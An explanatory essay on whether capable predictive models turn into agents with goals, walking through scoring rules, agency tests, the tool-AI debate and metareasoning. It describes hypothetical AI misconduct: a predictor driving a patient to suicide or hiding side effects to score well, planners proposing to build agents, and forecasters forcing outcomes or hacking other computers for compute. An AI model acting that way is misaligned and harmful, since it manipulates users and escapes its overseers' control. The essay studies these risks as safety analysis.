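# Do strong predictive models become agents with goals of their own?

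## Prediction, agency and what it means for a machine to want something

A predictive model is a computer system that takes in data and gives out probabilities. Weather services use such models for rainfall, banks use them for loan defaults, and the language models behind chatbots begin as models that predict text. An agent is, roughly, a system that chooses its actions to achieve a goal. AI safety researchers disagree about how different the two are. The disagreement matters in practice because one proposal for making very capable AI safe is to build only the predictor. People would ask it questions and decide what to do with the answers. The machine would have no goals of its own, and therefore no reason to manipulate or endanger anyone.

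People might ask a machine only for probabilities, such as the chance of rain tomorrow or the chance that a certain drug shrinks a certain tumour. Some writers think such a machine would come to want something if it were good enough at its job. Others think this confuses two different things. A fair amount of the disagreement depends on the meaning of "want" and a few other words that researchers use loosely.

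### Predictors, world models and agents

A *predictor* is a system whose output is a probability for each possible observation or answer. It usually contains a *world model*, meaning whatever in the system lets it work out what will happen, or what would happen if somebody did something. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that computer vision researchers often use the term for video generators, while roboticists use it for learned dynamics that help a machine plan safely. Under the paper's own narrower core definition, a world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and something else has to supply the objective and select the action.

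*Steering* means selecting actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. An *agent* is a system that selects its outputs for their effects, and would select different outputs if the effects were different.

In *Prediction and Decision*, which is about people and not machines, the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi (2026) distinguishes prediction from decision by the reasons behind each. You might predict that you will lose a match because your opponent is better, or decide to lose it because you see some advantage in losing. Either way you expect to lose, but the prediction rests on evidence, while the decision rests on considerations in favour of losing. Neither kind of reason can substitute for the other, however much of it you have. In Hieronymi's example, neuroscientists put a chip in your brain and credibly tell you that they will make you go for a walk at lunchtime. You now predict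 the walk, but to take it intentionally you still have to decide to. Hieronymi also stresses that people constantly mix the two activities. A player may throw a match, for instance, because she predicts that she would lose anyway and wants to save her strength. So even if the distinction is sound, it doesn't settle how much deciding a predictive system does.

### Training and scoring

Most present-day predictors are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Engineers train them by *gradient descent*. They feed in an example whose answer they already know, such as the opening of a sentence, and compute a *loss*, a number that is larger the worse the network's output was. The training program uses calculus to find which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss, moves each parameter slightly in that direction,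 and repeats this on further examples, often many millions of times. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is all the parameters together, L is the loss, ∇L is its slope and η is the step size. Training tends to keep whatever internal procedure lowers the loss, and nobody writes that procedure down for the network. After training, the engineers normally freeze the parameters.

What the loss measures therefore matters a good deal. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shows how a reasonable-looking choice goes wrong. Suppose the machine's reward is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred, and it estimates that one of two outcomes has an 80% chance. If it reports 80% and 20%, its average reward is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (The supplement gives 0.64, which leaves out the second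 term.) If it reports 100% for the likelier outcome, its average reward is 0.8. Training on this rule would produce a machine that always reports certainty.

A *proper scoring rule* is a way of grading forecasts under which stating one's true probability gives the best expected score, so long as the forecast does not affect the outcome. AI developers mostly use the logarithmic score, in which the forecaster receives the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. That is zero for a certainty that came true and minus infinity for an event that it had ruled out. If the forecaster believes that the chance of rain is p and reports q, its expected score is

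p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

Setting the slope with respect to q to zero gives p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which holds only when q = p. With a belief of 80%, an honest report scores about −0.50 on average and an exaggerated report of 99% scores about −0.93. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the logarithmic rule, unlike other proper rules, conveniently gives the same total score whether the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground are treated as one question or two.

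The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, uses squared error instead. It is a loss, so lower is better. Write o = 1 if it rains and o = 0 if it does not; the loss is (q − o)². Its expected value is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term (q − p)² vanishes when q = p, so honesty is again the best policy, and an honest forecaster with belief p expects a loss of p(1 − p). For a belief of 80% that is 0.16. For a coin toss it is 0.25, and for a near-certainty of 99% it is about 0.01. No trick of reporting gets below this floor. To do better the forecaster has to find out or work out something that moves its belief closer to 0 or 1. (If its forecasts could themselves make events more certain, that would lower the floor too, which is why the definition carries a proviso about not affecting the outcome.)

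Two predictors with the same information should therefore converge on the same probabilities as they improve. Getting better at steering does not make goals converge in the same way. In the supplement's example, two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled and still work for opposite results. A scoring rule determines what an ideal predictor would output, but not how a real predictor produces its output, and the dispute is mostly about that internal process.

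### Four senses of "desire"

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. The reference to belief excludes tics. A woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter, but she does not want to. Replacing the reference to belief with a requirement of persistence gives *wanting in the behavioural sense*, which means reliably steering towards an outcome around obstacles, with or without any feeling. The chess program Stockfish wants checkmate in this sense, because it reaches checkmate whatever its human opponents try.

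Steering of this kind can have quite different causes. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an article on an explanatory website, describes *consequentialist reasoning* as choosing an action because of its predicted results, which is distinct from the ethical theory of the same name. A chess program that searches ahead through possible moves does this within its small domain. The article contrasts this with "pseudoconsequentialism", in which past results have shaped the behaviour without any forecasting. Spiders weave webs that catch flies because earlier webs caught flies. A program that has learned the video game Pong by trial and error may only be repeating whatever won last time. The two are easy to tell apart when the surroundings change, but hard otherwise. For example, natural selection, which does no forecasting, did not respond at once when humans took up birth control.

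A looser sense of "want" comes from the intentional stance, a method of prediction that the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes in *True Believers* (1981). One treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and desire given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For example, one can predict that a chess computer will not take a knight because it "knows" that it would lose a rook. The method even works a little for lightning, which, an electrician told Dennett, "always wants to find the best way to ground". Dennett excludes a lectern credited with a strong desire to stay where it is, because the stance yields no prediction that we did not already have. Anyone can adopt the stance towards anything, but Dennett holds that whether it then predicts well is an objective fact.

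Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, takes the idea further from realism than Dennett does. A slime mould, a single cell with no nervous system, can find the shortest route through a maze to food. On Hallgren's account, a control theorist sees feedback loops there, a developmental biologist sees goal-directed behaviour, and a cognitive scientist sees no agency. Hallgren treats these as rival ways of compressing the same behaviour, each good for certain predictions, rather than as discoveries about what the mould really is. Dennett's version seems more useful for the question about predictors, because it lets us test whether "it is trying to bring about X" forecasts a machine's outputs better than "it reports its best estimate" does.

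A desire can also mean a goal that the system represents internally and acts on. Researchers have recently begun to look for such goals experimentally. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through small grid mazes towards a goal square. When the way led through a locked door, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards it. We can't quite tell from behaviour alone whether the model was pursuing only the goal square or keys as well. The researchers then decoded the network's internal activity and recovered a coarse map with approximate positions for the model and the goal, and the model's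 moves broadly matched this map.

A map with the goal square marked on it is evidence of something, but it isn't enough to show that the network has a goal, because a network that only predicted somebody else's moves through the maze would probably need the same mark. The mark would count as the network's goal if it helped select the network's own actions. Arghal and colleagues say that there is no established method for attributing goals to such systems.

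Finally, desire can mean something felt. Some philosophers hold that to desire a thing is to be disposed to take pleasure in it. One of them, Galen Strawson, argues that creatures with no capacity to act could have desires because of their feelings alone. Whether a machine could have such desires is a question about consciousness, and neither side of the dispute about predictors relies on an answer. The two sides disagree about whether predictors steer toward outcomes, whether ascribing goals to them predicts their behavior well, and whether they represent goals internally.

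### A test for agency

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose in *Discovering Agents* that an agent is anything that would change its policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) if its actions had different effects. One can turn this definition into an experiment that tests whether a system's output would have been different if its effects on the world had been different.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 90% and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left gets it 30% of the time. If the experimenters change the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, a mouse that has had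 the chance to learn this goes left. It also learns to go left if they instead change the ice so that it usually carries the mouse the wrong way.

The method also separates ends from means. If the experimenters stop the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, which shows that it cared about position only as a way to get the cheese. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if somebody widened the pipe.

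Applying this test to a rain forecaster means holding the evidence about rain fixed and varying the effects of announcing the forecast. A forecast that changes when the clouds change shows only sensitivity to evidence. Suppose that announcing 80% would lead the operators to double the machine's memory, and that the machine has this information. If it would otherwise have forecast 70%, it is choosing its forecasts for their effects. If it would have forecast 80% anyway, it did not choose that answer for that effect, however good its world model is.

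Two complications matter for AI. The first, which Kenton and colleagues point out, is that a thermostat fails the test on its own, since it would carry on as before if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. The same goes for most systems produced by *reinforcement learning*, which is training that strengthens whatever behaviour led to a high reward. The frozen policy generally fails on its own but passes when considered together with its training. I agree with this for a simple game-player, but a frozen network that can read about a change in its circumstances and act differently as a result ought to pass by itself, as a person would. The second complication is that the verdict depends on which variables the investigator includes in the model. If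 the investigator leaves out the thing a system is really after, a mere means to it will look like the goal. For each of the cases that follow, from a route planner to a proposed AI scientist, we therefore have to say exactly what we are testing.

### The argument in five steps

The working notes *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, posted on the forum LessWrong, give a short argument that a strong predictor would come to want something. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* similarly argues that even choosing which thoughts to think, and in what order, is a form of steering.

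1. Hard predictions need choices about computation. A predictor cannot work everything out, so it has to make *internal decisions*, selections among its own computations: what to attend to, what to work out next, when to stop and answer.
2. The predictor makes those choices for their results. It pursues one line of calculation over another because that line is likelier to improve the answer.
3. Training rewards good choosing, because parameters that choose well give a lower loss.
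4. Good choosing extends to new options. If the system becomes able to get more computing power by hacking the hardware it runs on, the natural continuation is to use that ability as well. (The notes offer this as a default assumption and not as a certainty.)
5. So the predictor acts as though it wants something: accurate predictions, and whatever helps to get them.

A commenter on the same notes takes the opposing view that prediction and agency are distinct, and that a system gets goals only from how people train or use it. The commenter argues that developers fit predictors to past observations, so any part of the network that gave up accuracy to influence events would raise the loss, and gradient descent would remove it.

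## A route planner that shows its answer and does nothing else

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published an early and detailed defence of the view that a machine gets its goals only from how people build and use it. The defence was part of his critique of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that hoped to build AI with safe goals. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints that part, and its main example is Google Maps.

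Google Maps considers several routes, scores each on factors like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Karnofsky called this kind of software a *tool*. He granted that one could fit a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) to its behaviour, as to any other. But he argued that the program does not work by maximising such a function, so there is no reason to expect it to trick the driver to get a higher value.

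He described tools and agents as two short programs:

- A tool (1) calculates which action A would maximise a parameter P, given an existing data set D, and (2) summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably cause and which other actions score well.
- An agent (1) calculates which action A would maximise P, given D, and (2) executes A.

If programmers can separate a program's calculation from what it does with the result, they can choose whether to build a program that shows the result or one that acts on it. Karnofsky thought that almost all existing software allowed this separation. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have listed its candidate answers with a score for each.

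Step 1 of the tool's program works out which action would make P large, and step 2 reports the result. Neither step is an instruction to make P large, so Karnofsky called it a "category error" to describe such a program as wanting something. The tool also doesn't count as an agent under the test of Kenton and colleagues. A driver might always turn left when the screen shows right, and right when it shows left. Given this information, a system that chose its displays in order to get her home would swap the lefts and rights, as the mouse learned to do on the reversed ice. Karnofsky's tool, given the same information, would still show the original route, because it scores routes on the assumption that somebody drives them.

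Karnofsky also answered the objection that a good scorer must gather data, which is already a kind of action. The tool uses only the existing data, D. If more data would help, it displays a request for them, with the reasons.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). Karnofsky had described his tool as a loop that goes through all possible actions, predicts the outcome of each, and keeps the best. Yudkowsky pointed out that even a route planner can't check every possible action, and that harder problems are much worse. We can work out exactly what any sequence of turns does to a Rubik's Cube, yet researchers took about thirty years to find a program that solves every position in at most twenty moves. A powerful planner would have to settle for a good answer, and which answer it found would depend on its search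 methods as well as on P.

The reporting step is hard too. A chess computer's actual reason for recommending a move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, a reader can't check by hand how the protein will fold. We could address this by requiring that the user understand the plan, but the program would then have to predict what the user will believe and score its reports accordingly.

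Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter to show how a program that only displays answers could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports, with 99.999% reliability, that death is near and unavoidable. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost and makes the prediction come true. A program scored on how well things turn out for the patient, instead of on accuracy, can fail differently, by displaying something false because believing it would lead the patient to a good result. Yudkowsky concluded that an instruction to make suggestions and do nothing else is "just more English" until somebody turns it into mathematics.

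In the comments, Karnofsky offered a more exact version. He took AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, and proposed that programmers compute its best policy. A fixed procedure with no utility function would then print the policy and answer questions about its effects. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI's internal models could take any form, so no simple printer could translate them. He added that even if the models were easier to translate, the printer would need information about which effects people care about. Suppose two plans both rescue your grandmother from a burning house, but one destroys her music collection. A printer with no information about the value of music might not mention the loss, and a printer that listed every effect would never finish. Karnofsky answered that Google Maps also calculates in a way unlike human thought, yet has an interface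 people can use.

A fixed printer seems to solve the case of the despairing patient, because the program no longer picks its words for their effect on the reader, but people may not understand the output. Karnofsky's tool is therefore safe from this kind of manipulation as long as the search doesn't include how to display the answer. Yudkowsky's examples show why engineers with a hard problem would be tempted to include it. They might also be tempted to drop the display and let the program act directly. As Yudkowsky noted, a car does not ask the driver's permission before it applies stability control. The essayist Gwern Branwen later argued at length that agents would outcompete tools.

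### A plan to build an agent

In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Stuart Armstrong found a problem that remains even if the display is fixed and honest. He supposes that a tool has to find the best plan for some goal, using only the resources of the people who ask. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be the cleverest thing they own. So for almost any goal, the best plan is "turn me into an agent AI with that goal", and the cleverer the tool, the better this plan is. A less direct plan might turn the tool into an agent as a by-product of something complicated, or lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

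One commenter objected that a tool told to make a million paperclips and then stop would not create an agent that never stops, just as Google Maps does not send you to Timbuktu when you ask for Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong replied that a tool can suggest one plan and stop as instructed, but that plan may still create an agent. He conceded that his argument describes a toy situation and that it is unclear how far it applies to real systems.

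The word "want" in Armstrong's title is misleading. His tool ranks "make me an agent" first for the same reason that Google Maps ranks a motorway first, and it would do so even if its data showed that nobody would follow the plan. Armstrong adds that a tool with preferences of its own might hide such a plan from its users, but Karnofsky's tool has none. If people carried out the plan, they would create an agent that does want things.

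### The search and the person who acts on it

In September 2021 Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a long written conversation with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher. Ngo suggested that a system could plan far better than any person and yet only write its plans down for people to read. Yudkowsky asked why that would be safer. He argued that if a machine designs a dangerous strand of DNA, it hardly matters whether the machine emails the sequence to the laboratory or a person retypes it. He asked Ngo to imagine a mindless device, a faulty time machine that emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. Some of those outputs would kill people nearby, because those people could otherwise interfere with paperclip production.

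Ngo then proposed a planner that solves only hypothetical problems. Yudkowsky accepted that the idea was coherent and probably somewhat safer, but said anyone could make the planner dangerous without changing its internals by entering a description of the real world as the hypothetical. Ngo also thought training might produce a planner that spent 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on influencing its readers. Yudkowsky answered that 1% would be plenty if the planner spent it working out how to kill them.

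Raemon, a writer on LessWrong, tried to pin down the disagreement in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), a partly fictional dialogue with the researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. He argues that most plans near the top involve acquiring resources and setting up something that does consequentialist reasoning, because these help with nearly any hard task. Most ways of acquiring resources also conflict with human values, which are complicated and which the request for a cure does not spell out. In this argument, the danger is present in the list before anyone chooses or executes a plan, and so it is present in any search strong enough to find the top entries.

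Ngo objected in the comments that the argument proves too much. He replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster through solving the Riemann hypothesis and founding a billion-dollar company to taking over the galaxy. The argument reads the same each time, yet it is clearly wrong about chess, and Ngo guessed that it was wrong about the Riemann hypothesis too. He agreed that a highly agentic system would be better at all these tasks, but he asked whether the first system to do a given task well has to be highly agentic. People are bad enough at chess for a simple search program to beat them, and they may be just as bad at medical research.

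Several commenters replied that chess programs are safe because they deal only with the board. A general system that knew about the outside world might find that the surest way to beat a grandmaster is to ask how his trip to Madrid went, so that he realises it knows about his affair and loses on purpose. *Chess bots do not have goals* denies that chess programs try to win at all, and points out that they don't react to illegal moves, bait weaker players into mistakes or look for more games to win. Stockfish may still want checkmate in the behavioural sense, but it steers only what happens on the board.

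Commenters also disputed whether people could simply reject the bad plans. One saw no great difference between one good plan in a hundred and one in ten billion, since picking out the good plan takes about 7 bits of information in the first case and 33 in the second. This commenter suggested training a network to imitate human judgements of plans, then searching for plans that it rates highly. A sceptic replied that the judgements take too long. At ten hours each, ten billion plans would take one person about 11 million years. (The sceptic's own figure was 100,000 years, for one good plan in a hundred million.) The first commenter answered that people can compare two bad plans and reward the less bad one, so they need not wait for a good one to appear.

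Mistakes in checking are harder to work around. Suppose harmful plans outnumber good ones by 10⁵⁰ to 1, and the checkers wrongly pass one harmful plan in a million. Then 10⁴⁴ harmful plans get through for every good one. If harmful plans outnumber good ones by only 100 to 1, the same checkers pass 10,000 good plans for every harmful one. The result depends heavily on the true ratio, and the figures in the discussion are guesses. Repeated checks would help only to the extent that they don't all make the same mistakes.

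Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, doubted that people could get a complete plan to inspect. A plan for a biology research programme would need a branch for every possible result of every experiment, including results that force the researchers to rethink their theories. "Run this reasoner and do as it recommends" is a far shorter plan. So on a hard enough problem, Soares argued, an oracle (an AI system that only answers questions) will find no plan, run out of time or memory, propose a reasoner, or ask for observations and give one action at a time. People then have to make sure that the proposed reasoner is safe, or that the oracle itself is safe if it gives one action at a time. This resembles Armstrong's conclusion, though Soares allowed that fast trial and error might be enough to cure cancer.

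### Roads and cures

How much this applies to a tool depends partly on what kind of answer it can give. One of Raemon's commenters compared two systems asked for a cancer treatment. One must answer with a chemical mixture to inject, and the other with a program to upload to a server. The mixture could in principle contain tiny robots that seize power and then research cancer, but an ordinary drug is a far simpler answer. The program has to gain some influence over the world before it can help a patient.

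A small example shows how a route search differs from a search for cures. A driver wants the fastest way to the station, and the program uses A* search, a standard method that Yudkowsky also mentions. For each junction, it adds the minutes needed to get there to an optimistic estimate of the minutes remaining, which assumes a straight, clear road. The park is 6 minutes away and at least 9 from the station, so a route through it takes at least 15. The bridge is 10 minutes away and at least 12 from the station, so a route over it takes at least 22. The program therefore looks beyond the park first and finds a road that reaches the station in 14 minutes, for a total of 20. Any route over the bridge would take longer, so the program ignores the roads beyond it and displays the route through the park.

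Now let a similar program search for a treatment. Each plan gets one point per percentage point of the chance that the disease will be gone, and loses one point for every $1,000 that the patient pays. A drug costs $20,000 and cures 70% of the patients who finish the course, so it scores 50. Surgery costs $60,000 and cures 90%, so it scores 30. But 40% of patients give up the drug, which they have already paid for, if the report mentions an unpleasant side effect, and 60% commit suicide if the report predicts certain death. (These numbers are invented.)

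| Report | Reader left out of the model | Reader's reaction included | Reaction included, patient must survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug, side effect mentioned | 50 | 22 | 22 |
| Drug, side effect omitted | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Surgery | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| "You will certainly die" | 0 | 60 | 0 |

If the program ignores the reader's reaction, it assumes that the patient follows the plan, and the wording of the report makes no difference. If it includes the reaction, the report that predicts death ranks first. The programmers might require that the patient survive, but then the report that hides the side effect ranks first. In all three columns, the program scores candidates and displays the best, as the route planner did.

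A commenter on Karnofsky's critique noticed that "predict the outcome" could mean predicting what happens if people carry out the action, or what happens if the computer outputs it. Karnofsky is right that the program has no goals of its own if the first meaning is intended. On the second, the program chooses its output based on the effects that output will have, which makes it an agent by the definition used so far, even though it only puts words on a screen.

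A planner that leaves the reader out can still produce harmful plans. If we add a plan to steal the drug, it scores 70 and ranks first, because the criterion counts only the patient's money and stealing costs the patient nothing. The program would display this plan even if it had information that nobody would ever follow it, so it can find a harmful plan without wanting anyone to carry it out. Google Maps is safe mainly because it searches only roads, scores them by things like travel time, and has no model of the driver's mind.

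The route search did make one kind of choice for the sake of its results, when it looked beyond the park and not beyond the bridge. Karnofsky quoted an older argument by Yudkowsky that even an AI built only to answer questions needs goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this vague and objected that it didn't account for ordinary software, which optimises perfectly well as a tool.

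## A predictor that must choose what to compute

The argument that Karnofsky found vague comes from Yudkowsky's blog post *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). Yudkowsky argued that a question-answering machine "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it has to plan what to learn and then pick one answer from all possible responses. He was replying to people who propose such machines and often say they would need no goals. He thought people miss this need because they pursue goals without noticing when they answer questions themselves. If somebody asks you the time and you say "7:30", you don't feel that you are pursuing a goal, but you had to look at a watch, which you had bought for that sort of purpose.

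Computer scientists had by then spent decades studying how a program should decide what to compute. We can use their theory, called *metareasoning*, to express Yudkowsky's claim in numbers.

### The value of a computation

*Selecting Computations* (2014) traces the theory to 1968, when Matheson noted that choosing what to calculate is itself a decision problem. Matheson drew on Howard's 1966 information value theory, in which the value of an observation is how much it improves the decision that follows. Between 1988 and 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a theory of *rational metareasoning* and used it to control the search in a program that plays the board game Othello.

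Russell and Wefald treated computations as actions. When a game-playing program examines one more line of play, it spends time, and it may switch to a better move. The *value of a computation* is the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of computing. If the program has beliefs b and might run computation c, then

value of c = E[Q(b′)] − Q(b) − cost(c).

Here b′ stands for the program's beliefs after the computation, Q for the expected quality of the best decision it can make with given beliefs, and E for the average over possible results. As *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) explains, the ideal program always runs the computation with the highest value, and it stops and acts when no computation has a positive value.

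This formula assumes that the program stops thinking immediately after c. Russell and Wefald's full definition assumes that it continues thinking optimally. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that the full value is usually intractable to compute. Programs therefore often use the one-step version.

*Learning to select computations* (2017) presents a formal model in which computations "have no external effects". Each computation changes the program's beliefs and incurs a penalty, and it can add to the reward only through the final decision.

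### Two calculations and a forecast

A forecaster's decision is which probability to report. Under the Brier score, an honest forecaster with belief p expects a loss of p(1 − p), so a belief of 0.6 means an expected loss of 0.24. Suppose the forecaster can run either of two calculations before it reports. (The numbers are invented, and the costs are in the same units as the loss.)

- Calculation A will move its belief to 0.9 or to 0.3, with equal chances. The expected loss becomes the average of 0.09 and 0.21, which is 0.15. That is an improvement of 0.09, and A costs 0.05, so its value is 0.04.
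- Calculation B will move its belief to 0.7 or to 0.5, with equal chances. The expected loss becomes 0.23. That is an improvement of 0.01, and B costs 0.005, so its value is 0.005.

The forecaster should run A. In both cases its average belief afterwards is still 0.6, and this has to be so. If it expected a calculation to raise its belief on average, it ought to have raised it already. A little algebra then shows that the improvement equals the variance of the new belief:

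p(1 − p) − E[p′(1 − p′)] = E[p′²] − p² = Var(p′).

Calculation A moves the belief up or down by 0.3, and 0.3² is 0.09. Calculation B moves it by 0.1, and 0.1² is 0.01. A good forecaster therefore looks for calculations that take little compute but could change its belief a lot.

*Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999) summarises a chapter in which Russell and Wefald give two reasons to skip a computation: it may use more resources than its result is worth, or it may be unable to make any difference. The second reason often saves an ordinary decision-maker a lot of thinking. For example, if you take an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 0.4, calculation B is useless to you, because you will take the umbrella at both 0.7 and 0.5. A forecaster judged by its Brier score gains from every calculation that might shift its belief, so only the first reason can justify skipping one.

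The one-step formula can also make a forecaster stop too early. Suppose two fair coins have been tossed out of sight, and the forecaster must give the chance that they match. Working out how one coin landed carries a penalty of 0.05 and leaves its belief at 0.5, so the one-step value is −0.05 and the forecaster stops. But working out both would cut its loss from 0.25 to 0 for a total penalty of 0.10, a net gain of 0.15. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) points to the same difference between a computation's immediate value and the value of the further computations it makes possible. So on hard questions, a predictor does better if it plans several steps of its own thinking ahead, and such planning looks more like pursuing a goal than a single choice between A and B does.

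### Branwen's levels of action

Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* applies this idea to nearly everything that happens in and around a neural network. It describes choices at several levels, each of which can improve the network's answers:

- Within one computation, a network can use *attention* to concentrate on the parts of the input that matter, and *adaptive computation* to work longer on hard cases. Some networks also choose what to write to a memory and what to look up in it.
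- During training, a program can choose which examples the network learns from next and how far to adjust each parameter.
- A system can request new data, which is called *active learning*.
- An automated search can choose the design of the network, such as the number of layers.
- A system can act on its surroundings and learn from the results. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves of human players. Playing against itself then took it from professional to superhuman strength.

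A network that can choose its own examples may need far fewer of them. Suppose it has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1, where every number below the cut-off is "safe" and every number above it is "unsafe". With examples at random points, it needs roughly 100 to locate the cut-off to within about 0.01. If it can test the middle of the remaining range each time, it needs only seven, because seven halvings shrink the range to 1/128. The essay cites the general result that the number of examples needed for an error of ε can fall from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

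Branwen also calls it trivial to prove that agents are at least as good as tools, because an agent can always act as a tool by doing nothing except giving an answer. The agent therefore does as well as the tool even where other actions don't help, and better where they do. For this to hold, Branwen adds, the agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting and must look far enough ahead to benefit from exploration. Branwen also concedes that systems with more choices are harder to build and can need far more computing power to train.

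In effect, the proof shows that the best option on a long list is never worse than the best option on a shorter one. It ranks options by score and doesn't establish whether the extra score comes from knowledge or something else. Because it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, it gives people a reason to build agents. The essay also gives an economic reason. If a human's approval takes up half the time of every trade, no improvement to the program can more than double the speed of trading. Showing that a predictor becomes an agent through its own training takes a further argument. At several of Branwen's levels, the predictor doesn't make the choice itself. For instance, another program picks the number of layers.

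### An option outside the machine

Suppose the forecaster can also force the event to happen, instead of doing a calculation, for a penalty of 0.05. It would then assign the event a probability of 1, and its expected loss would fall to 0. The net gain, meaning the reduction in expected loss minus the penalty, is 0.19, nearly five times the gain from A. A forecaster that considers this option and ranks its options by net gain will choose it.

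Lauro Langosco's LessWrong notes of 15 April 2022, which are behind the five-step argument, begin with a similar case. A system that must predict what a camera will see could get a perfect score by taking control of the camera and feeding it a blank signal forever. As a fix, Langosco considers grading the system on what would have happened if it had output nothing and had not otherwise affected the world. Under that rule, the forecaster gains nothing by forcing the event, because doing so gives it no information about what would have happened without its interference, and it ends up 0.05 worse off.

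But suppose the forecaster can instead break into other computers and use them to settle the question. Its credence will then be 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. The expected loss is again 0, and if we subtract 0.05 for the effort of breaking in, the net gain is again 0.19. Breaking in has no effect on the event, so grading the forecaster on the undisturbed outcome does not discourage it from doing so.

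| Option | Expected loss afterwards | Cost | Net gain | Net gain if graded on the undisturbed outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation A | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Calculation B | 0.23 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Force the event to happen | 0 | 0.05 | 0.19 | −0.05 |
| Break into more computers | 0 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Langosco raises the same problem, that a system might affect the world by routes other than its answers, for example by altering its internal activity in a way that hacks the computer it runs on. Writing an objective that rules out all such routes seems infeasible to Langosco.

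The table assumes that all four options are on the list. A weather service might train a small network to decide which of 50 simulations to run before each forecast, and reward it according to how much each run improved the forecast. This network would rank computations by their results, as the theory prescribes. But its output is a number from 1 to 50, and none of those numbers stands for breaking into another computer. For such a system to reach the last row of the table, something would have to add that option to the list, and something would have to predict its effect on the score. A strong general predictor could probably make that prediction, since its job is to model the world, but it is harder to explain why it would generate the option at all.

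Langosco assumes by default that if a predictor chooses well among its existing options, it would also choose well among new ones. The predictor became general because generality improved its predictions, so Langosco expects it to use any new ability for prediction too.

More than one internal rule fits the same training, which is a difficulty for this default. One forecaster might rank its options by how much they reduce its expected loss, and another by the variance of the belief they would produce. The two rules agree exactly on calculations, as the algebra above showed, so a forecaster that had only ever run calculations could have learned either. They disagree about forcing the event. The first forecaster values that at 0.19, while the second values it at −0.05 because a belief that is certain to be 1 has no variance. Both would break into more computers if they considered it. So even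 if we know that a predictor chooses its calculations well, we don't know what it would do with a different kind of option.

In some systems the list already includes outside actions. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), on programs that operate a computer's screen, uses Russell and Wefald's method of weighing benefits against drawbacks but warns that some of the activities it weighs are external. The program may have to interact with its environment to get an observation, and a single tool may both return information and carry out actions. Similarly, a forecaster that can browse the web may use the same command to open a page, which gathers information, and to submit a form on that page, which changes the world.

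### Steering towards accuracy

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a related case under the heading "Impure Predictors". It argues that superhuman predictions take work, and that real AI systems have no separate modules for predicting and steering. Someone who wants to predict part of the physical world may have to develop a theory, and may realise halfway through building an apparatus that it needs stronger magnets.

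The supplement sums up its contrast between predictions and goals as "accuracy converges; steering does not". More data and computing power may well fix a mistaken prediction, but they don't correct a system that steers towards the wrong goal.

This contrast doesn't quite fit the choice of calculations. The formula for the value of a computation already sets the goal, which is to improve the score. Two forecasters may work through a problem in different orders, but a calculation is useful to either of them only if it is likely to improve the answer. One could therefore argue that this kind of steering has a harmless target, and that the supplement has not shown anything worse.

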